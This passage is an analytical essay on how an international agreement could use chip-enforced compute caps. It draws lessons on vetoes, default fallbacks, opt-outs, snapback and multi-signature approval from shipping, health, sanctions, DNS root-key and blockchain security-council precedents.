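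The United States had also threatened supporters with sanctions, visa restrictions, tariffs and port fees. According to Climate Home News, such measures would hit small countries with large shipping registries hardest, and two of these, Liberia and the Bahamas, changed sides. Because MARPOL counts tonnage as well as states, pressure on a few registries can endanger a change that most governments want. An AI agreement that weighted objections by computing power would make the countries with the largest data centres similarly attractive targets for such pressure.

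A year later, the framework still had no adoption vote. *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reports that the IMO's environment committee, which met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026, used the day set aside for resuming the special session to continue negotiating. Several delegations now argued that compulsory payments did not belong in that part of MARPOL. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said he did not call a vote because he feared that a decision at the expense of unity would complicate the later work on guidelines, verification and certification.

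The meeting produced a three-page outline for a new legal text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most parties still back the original framework, which the outline weakens. The new text would begin with one emissions target instead of two, and let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into a common fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) lists a one-day session on 8 April 2027 and a full meeting that October, after which the special session could resume.

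Counting silence as consent speeds up an amendment only after a vote has adopted it and started the period for objections. Opponents of the framework therefore had good reason to fight it before adoption, when delay still helped them, because silence afterwards would have counted as acceptance. An AI agreement could reduce such fights by specifying in advance which changes use tacit acceptance, instead of letting each meeting choose. States would argue about that list before joining, but opponents could not persuade a later majority to abandon the procedure during a dispute.

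### Opting out of the health regulations

The International Health Regulations, which require states to detect, report and respond to disease outbreaks, also count silence as consent. Under Article 22 of the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), regulations that its assembly adopts bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation in time. But each state decides only for itself, so objections can't add up to defeat a change.

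On 1 June 2024, the assembly adopted a package of amendments by consensus. They created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to name a national authority to carry out the regulations. The WHO notified governments on 19 September. Most had ten months to reject the amendments, which took effect on 19 September 2025 for those that did not. A 2022 amendment had shortened this period from 18 months, but the four states that rejected that amendment kept the longer period. A state that rejects a change to the procedure can therefore keep using the old one.

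The United States rejected the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. It had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the amendments would still have bound the country if it had not rejected them. A few other states, including Italy, also opted out.

If an AI agreement worked this way, E could reject a cut in the cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, and its chips would keep the old policy while the others moved to the new one. No party could block the change for the rest. But a lower cap may lose most of its value if the party with the largest data centres opts out, whereas outbreak reports are useful even if one country doesn't send any. E would also benefit from the others' restraint without accepting the lower cap itself. The others could cancel the cut automatically if E opted out, but that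 would restore E's veto. With an early deadline for opting out, they would at least know E's decision before they lowered their own caps.

### A veto that could not save the Iran deal

In the UN Security Council, a resolution needs nine of 15 votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. When governments agreed in 2015 to lift UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme, the Western states faced an obvious problem. If Iran broke the limits, Russia or China could veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231 solved this by reversing the question, in a procedure that diplomats called snapback:

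1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If the Council adopts no such resolution, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions return.

A permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution in the second step, but it could not use its veto to save the deal. Iran had no vote.

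| Date in 2025 | Event | Votes for, against and abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | Britain, France and Germany notify the Council | – |
| 19 September | A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted fails | 4, 9, 2 |
| 26 September | A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay fails | 4, 9, 2 |
| 27 September, evening in New York | The sanctions return | – |

Neither proposal came near nine votes, so no veto was necessary. The veto power still mattered, because it could have blocked either proposal even if Russia and China had won over another five members. The three European governments had offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran had to find terms that all three would accept, while they could restore the sanctions by waiting.

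The states that could restore the sanctions couldn't wait long, because their power to do so would end with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Sanctions would return 30 days after a notification, so the last practical date to notify was about 18 September. A party whose power to restore a limit is about to expire has a reason to use it even if talks are making progress. If the parties to an AI agreement want such a power to end, they could tie its end to an agreed assessment instead of a fixed date.

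Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions legally returned. They argue that the European governments skipped the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their own commitments, so the notification was void. In October they declared that Resolution 2231 had ended on schedule. The Europeans and the United States consider the sanctions fully in force. A state that rejects the procedure can decline to enforce the sanctions, so they restrict Iran's trade with some countries much more than with others.

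States had earlier disputed who could start the procedure. The United States left the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it claimed that it was still a participant under the resolution and sent its own notification. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the claim, and the Council's president took no action on it.

A similar rule for chips could make cautious parties more willing to accept a higher cap. Suppose the parties raise the cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, on condition that any one of them can start a 30-day countdown, after which the cap returns to 10²⁶ unless all five sign to keep it at 10²⁷. A would risk less by agreeing to the increase, since it could reverse the increase alone. E would risk more, because A could stop E's larger training runs at a month's notice and might demand concessions for leaving the cap alone.

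Chips would also settle both disputes by checking signatures, and would restore the old cap on every device even if Russia or China objected. But a chip that still listed a departed state's key would have accepted the American notification in 2020, and a signature check cannot show whether the alleged violation happened. The parties could require a second signature from an inspection body before the countdown starts, though that body could then block a justified notification.

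### Sanctions that lapse unless everyone renews them

The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia, which date from 2014, expire every six months unless the Council renews them. Renewal requires unanimity because the sanctions are foreign policy, so one member state can stop it by voting against. The Council also needed unanimity to impose the sanctions.

By the end of 2025, the Council had renewed the economic sanctions more than twenty times, sometimes only after a government had won concessions. In January 2025, Hungary held up the renewal until the European Commission gave it assurances about energy supplies. Two months later, Hungary again threatened to block a renewal, this time of a separate list of sanctioned people. The Council renewed the list after removing four people whose inclusion Hungary or others had disputed, along with some who had died. If Hungary had proposed removing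 the four at any other time, the other governments could simply have refused.

Chips would need renewals more often. With five parties and a policy that lasts three months, five years would bring 20 renewals and require 100 signatures under unanimity. If each signature has a 0.99 probability of arriving in time, independently of the rest, the chance of no lapse in five years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If any four of the five signatures are enough to renew the policy, the chance rises to 98%. The European record is much better than such a calculation would suggest, probably because no government wanted the blame for ending the sanctions. Wanting to avoid blame would not prevent a party from missing a signature because of a lost key or a cabinet crisis.

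In late 2025, the risk of a lapse became much more serious. About €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets was frozen in the Union, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository. Any government could have released the money by refusing one renewal, while the others were considering a large loan to Ukraine that relied on the assets staying frozen.

On 12 December, the Council adopted Regulation 2025/2600, which prohibits returning these assets to Russia and does not need renewal every six months. The Council acted under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the Union's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against. The Council justified the regulation on the grounds that releasing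 the money would help Russia continue the war and so cause serious economic difficulties in the Union.

Hungary called the move unlawful. The main legal objection is that freezing a foreign state's assets to influence a war is foreign policy, which the treaties require governments to decide unanimously, and that pointing to the economic effects doesn't remove that requirement. Critics also objected that Article 122 gives the European Parliament no vote and is meant for emergencies, while this freeze has no fixed end. Supporters could answer that suddenly losing €210 billion in security for Ukraine's finances would be an economic emergency by any standard. Like the vote that let the OPCW identify users of chemical weapons, the decision put a disputed measure under a procedure that one or two objectors could not block.

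Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta voted in favour but stated that their votes did not settle how the Union might use the money. A week later, European leaders failed to agree on lending it to Ukraine and decided to borrow €90 billion instead. The assets stayed frozen, and Hungary could no longer release them by doing nothing, but changing the default had not produced agreement on how to use them.

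On chips, a majority could switch procedures like this only if the design gave it a second way to authorise updates. If every renewal needed E's signature, so would an update that abolished the need for renewals. This would protect E from a creative reading of the agreement, but it would also leave the other four unable to bypass E if it kept demanding more in return for signing.

### One voting rule, two fallbacks

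The line example shows how much the default can matter. A prefers a cap of 25, B 25.5, C 26, D 26.5 and E 27 (all exponents of ten). Suppose the current policy is about to expire. In one design, the chips then fall back to a strict cap of 24. In the other, they operate without a cap, and the largest run anyone can afford is 28. The parties can replace either fallback with any cap that enough of them prefer.

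| If the parties agree on nothing | Caps that pass with 3 of 5 | With 4 of 5 | With 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap falls to 24 | Between 24 and 28 | Between 24 and 27 | Between 24 and 26 |
| The cap rises to 28 | Between 24 and 28 | Between 25 and 28 | Between 26 and 28 |

If three of the five parties must agree, the fallback does not affect what can pass. Under unanimity, the range that can pass with the strict fallback does not overlap the range with the loose one. A prefers the strict fallback of 24 to anything above 26, and E prefers the loose fallback of 28 to anything below 26. Parties that insist on unanimity therefore need to consider most carefully what happens if they fail to agree.

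The cases above suggest different defaults for chips, each of which strengthens a different party:

| What chips do if the parties agree on nothing further | Closest case | Who gains bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old cap | Explicit acceptance in shipping | The parties that like the old cap |
| Adopt a cap that has passed a first vote | Tacit acceptance in shipping | Supporters of the new cap |
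| Adopt it except where a party opts out | Health regulations | Parties that gain from others' restraint |
| Return to a stricter cap after one party's notice | Snapback | A, the most cautious party |
| Run without a cap | European sanctions on Russia | E, the least cautious party |

None of the cases matches a complete lockdown of the chips, in which a party that refused to renew would also shut down its own data centres. Hungary can threaten to block the renewal of European sanctions with little domestic harm, because its own economy would keep running if they lapsed.

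A fallback in the middle of the parties' preferred caps, such as the existing cap of 26, would not stay in the middle. If better algorithms lower every party's preferred cap by about 0.48 a year, a fallback of 26 that is ideal for C at the start will be close to ideal for D after one year and for E after two. To keep the balance they agreed on, the parties would have to write the fallback as a falling schedule, like the one for CFCs in the original Montreal Protocol.

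## Deployed systems in which several key holders approve changes

A chip policy that lasted three months would need new signatures four times a year. The internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, already follows that schedule. Servers called resolvers look up addresses for users, and many also check signatures on the answers. Those signatures all depend on one root key, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages for ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names.

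According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff and trusted volunteers from the internet community meet about four times a year to sign the next three months' working keys with the root key. The volunteers have two jobs, and no volunteer can do either alone. Some are officers attached to one of two sites, who help unlock the devices that hold the root key. Others hold shares of a recovery key needed to restore the root key from a backup.

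In 2026, each ceremony took place seven to nine weeks before the keys it signed were due for use, which left time to repeat a failed ceremony. Governments could likewise sign each chip policy two months before the old one expired, to leave time to negotiate if a government refused, but every new policy would then be at least two months old when it took effect.

The volunteers have a much easier task than governments would, because ICANN decides what the rules should be. In 2026 it asked for public comments on a plan to change the root key's algorithm. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) reports 12 submissions and no change to the plan's structure. The volunteers also gain nothing if the signatures lapse. The ceremonies are good evidence that a group can keep a shared key working for years, but they involve no bargaining between rivals.

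### Replacing a key that many devices trust

Changing the root key is similar to changing the list of approvers on a chip, because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new key before the old one is retired. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains the automatic method. The current key signs an announcement of the new one, and a resolver accepts the new key after observing it for 30 days. A resolver that misses the announcement will reject correct answers after the change, and its users will be unable to reach websites by name.

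ICANN planned the first change for 2017. The people needed to authorise it were available, but ICANN postponed it to 2018 because its measurements were too noisy to show how many resolvers were ready.

The second change took even longer. The pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling, and IANA then abandoned a key it had generated in 2023 because the hardware was nearing the end of its life. It generated a replacement in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. By July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send in data had adopted it. Branscombe (2026) wrote in *Key change* that most people would notice nothing unless AI-written code had set up its own configuration.

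The switch took place on 11 October 2026, more than 29 months after IANA generated the new key. Four days later ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned, though it was still assessing problems that some operators had reported, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027.

Chips with short licences would receive a change faster than resolvers do, since a chip that missed it would soon stop working. The parties would probably still want a period in which chips accepted both the old and new lists of approvers, to avoid locking down data centres by accident. If they were removing a state for cheating, some chips would still accept its signature until that period ended.

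### Councils that can change a network's rules

Blockchain security councils work more like a vote, because their members both decide whether to approve a change and sign it. Many oversee rollups, which are networks that process transactions separately and record the results on the Ethereum blockchain. Programs on Ethereum, called contracts, hold the money of each rollup's users and apply its rules. Each council member has a key, and the contracts accept new code once enough members have signed.

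L2BEAT, a research group that tracks these networks, publishes criteria for them and grades each network from Stage 0 to Stage 2. For Stage 1, L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* requires:

- a council of at least eight members, diverse enough to prevent any one party from having undue influence, whose names or pseudonyms are public.
- signatures from at least 75% of them, with all the keys of one organisation counting as one member.
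- at least seven days' notice of any change that does not come from the council, so that users can withdraw their money first.

The council must also include enough outsiders to stop the network's operator from acting alone. Base's *Security Council* describes these outsiders as a quorum-blocking group, and Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* puts their share at 26%. If six of eight members must sign, it takes three to block a change, so two outsiders, exactly a quarter of the council, would not be enough.

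Stage 2 requires 30 days' notice for unwanted changes, and the council may act immediately only on errors that the contracts can detect. A chip agreement could rarely use this exception, because a chip can't detect that a cap has become dangerous.

L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) compares how several councils work:

| Network | Signatures for an urgent change | Who chooses the members | Who else must sign |
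|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | Holders of the network's tokens | Nobody |
| Optimism | 10 of 13 | Voters, after nominations backed by leading delegates | The Optimism Foundation |
| Celo | 6 of 8 | No election | The company cLabs |
| Taiko | 7 of 9 | Taiko's own team | Nobody |

At Optimism and Celo, upgrades need a supermajority, and one organisation can veto them. Taiko's council can also use a slower procedure that needs only five signatures but gives token holders time to veto the change before it takes effect. Five states could adopt a similar rule, under which four signatures would lower a cap immediately and three would lower it after a month unless enough parties objected.

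Arbitrum's council can veto an upgrade that token holders have approved, but only with nine signatures. Four members can prevent the veto by not signing, and nobody can tell whether they supported the upgrade or were unavailable. A government might prefer to let a change through this way rather than publicly endorse it.

### A quick freeze and a slow release

Over a weekend in April 2026, a thief took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project, and held part of it on Arbitrum. Late that Monday evening, New York time, Arbitrum's council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to an address from which only a further decision by token holders could release it. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) gives the time as 11:26 p.m. on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared just after midnight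 on 21 April, so the date must have been 20 April.

The council had briefly changed a contract to send a transaction in the thief's name, then restored the original code. Many users thanked the council. Others objected that the same power could move anybody's money, and that no published rule defined when the council might use it. One asked whether the authorities had requested the freeze. DL News' *Arbitrum takes back $71m from Kelp DAO hacker* reports that critics saw a breach of the principle that nobody may move another user's assets without permission. Griff Green, a council member, replied that the members had spent "countless hours" debating the freeze.

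Releasing the money took longer. In May, token holders approved its transfer to a recovery fund with 90.96% support, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). By then a US court had restricted the transfer because people with unpaid judgments against North Korea claimed the money.

The council used the same power again on 29 October, when it froze assets stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance asked for their return a week later. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that voting was due to close on 4 December and that a delay of at least 18 days would follow. The assets therefore could not move until at least 54 days after the freeze. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) adds that Binance promised to cover the council members' legal costs and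 losses without limit.

Nine people could thus impose a restriction quickly, while lifting it took a public vote and several weeks. An AI agreement would have the same structure if it let a few parties lower the cap in an emergency but required broader consent to raise it again. However, the council's restriction applied to a thief, who had no seat on the council and few defenders. An emergency cut in the cap would restrict E, a member whose consent the others had needed to create the emergency power.

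Even a council whose members are not rivals can be slow. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) reports that its council completed an urgent repair in October 2025 about two hours after receiving notice. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council's notice of 24 May, reports that a repair that month to the contract that holds upgrades during their delay took nearly three days. No money was at risk in either case, so the members may not have hurried. According to L2BEAT, the council takes 24 hours or more on average because most members check each change with their own tools before signing. Governments would have at least as much to check, and their engineers would also need a political decision.

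L2BEAT therefore recommends giving somebody else the power to pause a network. At Optimism, the foundation can pause the network alone. The pause expires after six months, the council can lift it sooner, and the foundation can't repeat it without the council's approval. Requiring such approval would close a gap in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, which doesn't specify whether the Director-General may reissue an emergency order that has lapsed.

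*The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025) proposes letting any council member delay withdrawals for one or two weeks while the others gather six of eight signatures. If A could similarly pause all training runs above a certain size for two weeks, the parties would have time to study a warning. But A could also use that power to disrupt E's largest run just before it finished, so E would want a limit on how often A could pause runs alone.

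### Notice for the outvoted

A notice period protects users who oppose a change because they can withdraw their money before the change takes effect. The length of the period matters less if they can't leave. A state outvoted on a chip-enforced cap has nowhere to move its chips, and if the design let it remove the cap during the notice period, it could avoid every reduction in the cap.

Notice would still be useful before a cap rises. If C, D and E voted to raise it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, A and B could use the month's notice to seek a compromise, prepare their defences or decide whether to resume their own large training runs. They would no longer be limiting their training for the benefit of parties that had stopped doing so.

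The same notice could defeat the purpose of lowering a cap. Suppose the parties vote after an accident to lower the cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, with 30 days' notice. With the 10,000 H100 chips from the earlier example, E could train a model using more than twice the new limit before the cut took effect, without breaking any rule. Blockchain users who leave during a notice period mostly protect themselves, whereas a state that trains during one may create the danger that the others voted to prevent. This favours long notice for loosening and very short notice for tightening, although short notice would give E little time to rearrange work at its data centres.

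Delay also does not help a council whose members stop responding altogether. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* tests whether users could still withdraw their money if a council disappeared. Networks can pass by making pauses expire or by letting a minority of the council lift them. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, posted on the Starknet forum, argues that Stage 1 should not assume a permanently inactive council. A long silence is easier to imagine in an agreement between states, during a war or after a government's collapse.

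Optimism can remove members who stop responding while keeping the 75% threshold, as Lewellen describes in a guide for the security company OpenZeppelin. If three of its 13 members stop responding, all ten of the others must sign to make a change. After the three are removed, only eight of the ten must sign. Under the same threshold, five states would need four signatures, or three after removing one state. No major power is likely to accept losing its vote for staying silent, especially if it stays silent as a way of objecting.

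### Whether the signers were independent

Arbitrum once had two groups of signers. One could make an urgent change with nine of 12 signatures, and the other could make a delayed change with seven of 12. The first group was supposed to stop any harmful change by the second, but the same 12 people belonged to both, according to an analysis published by Goverland. If seven of them approved a harmful change, the other five could not reach the nine signatures needed to stop it, so the network was only as safe as the seven-signature rule. Arbitrum now requires nine signatures for both procedures.

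An AI agreement could make the same mistake by having governments sign once as approvers and again through an expert panel whose members they appoint. If those members take instructions from their governments, the panel's signature adds delay but no independent check.

Some councils have shown independence. L2BEAT reports that Arbitrum's operator can't count on any member to sign automatically, and attributes this to elections, rotation and technical skill. Taiko's council, by contrast, includes employees of the company whose changes it approves, and the company gives members few tools for checking those changes. Members who rely on one organisation to explain an update partly depend on it even if it doesn't employ them. Governments with few AI engineers would have the same problem with an update written in Washington or Beijing.

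A council's independence matters little if others control its powers, as the case of Scroll, another rollup, shows. Scroll chose the council's members, but most of them checked upgrades thoroughly and often found mistakes in the instructions they received. The company kept control of some operating settings. Over six days during one incident, it raised two of the multipliers used to calculate users' fees, which the council was neither assigned nor equipped to monitor. Scroll's team later dissolved the council. L2BEAT, whose review draws on first-hand experience of such councils, thinks that token holders should have voted on the dissolution and that users should have had at least 30 days' notice instead of seven.

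Optimism has the opposite weakness. Its elections don't automatically change the keys that the contracts accept, so the sitting council has to sign before newly elected members can replace it. States would face one of these dangers if they left the list of approvers to an outside body or to the current approvers alone.

L2BEAT counts several keys held by one organisation as one member, a rule that would be much harder to apply to governments. Suppose five states, A to E, must approve changes by four votes out of five, so any two can block a change. If D depends on E for its chips and always votes as E does, E has a veto that the agreement never gave it. Counting D and E as one approver would remove D's separate vote, which D would regard as an insult to its sovereignty. The other three could instead ask for a lower threshold. At three of five, D and E could no longer block a change by themselves,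 but they would need only one more signature to raise a cap set by the agreement.
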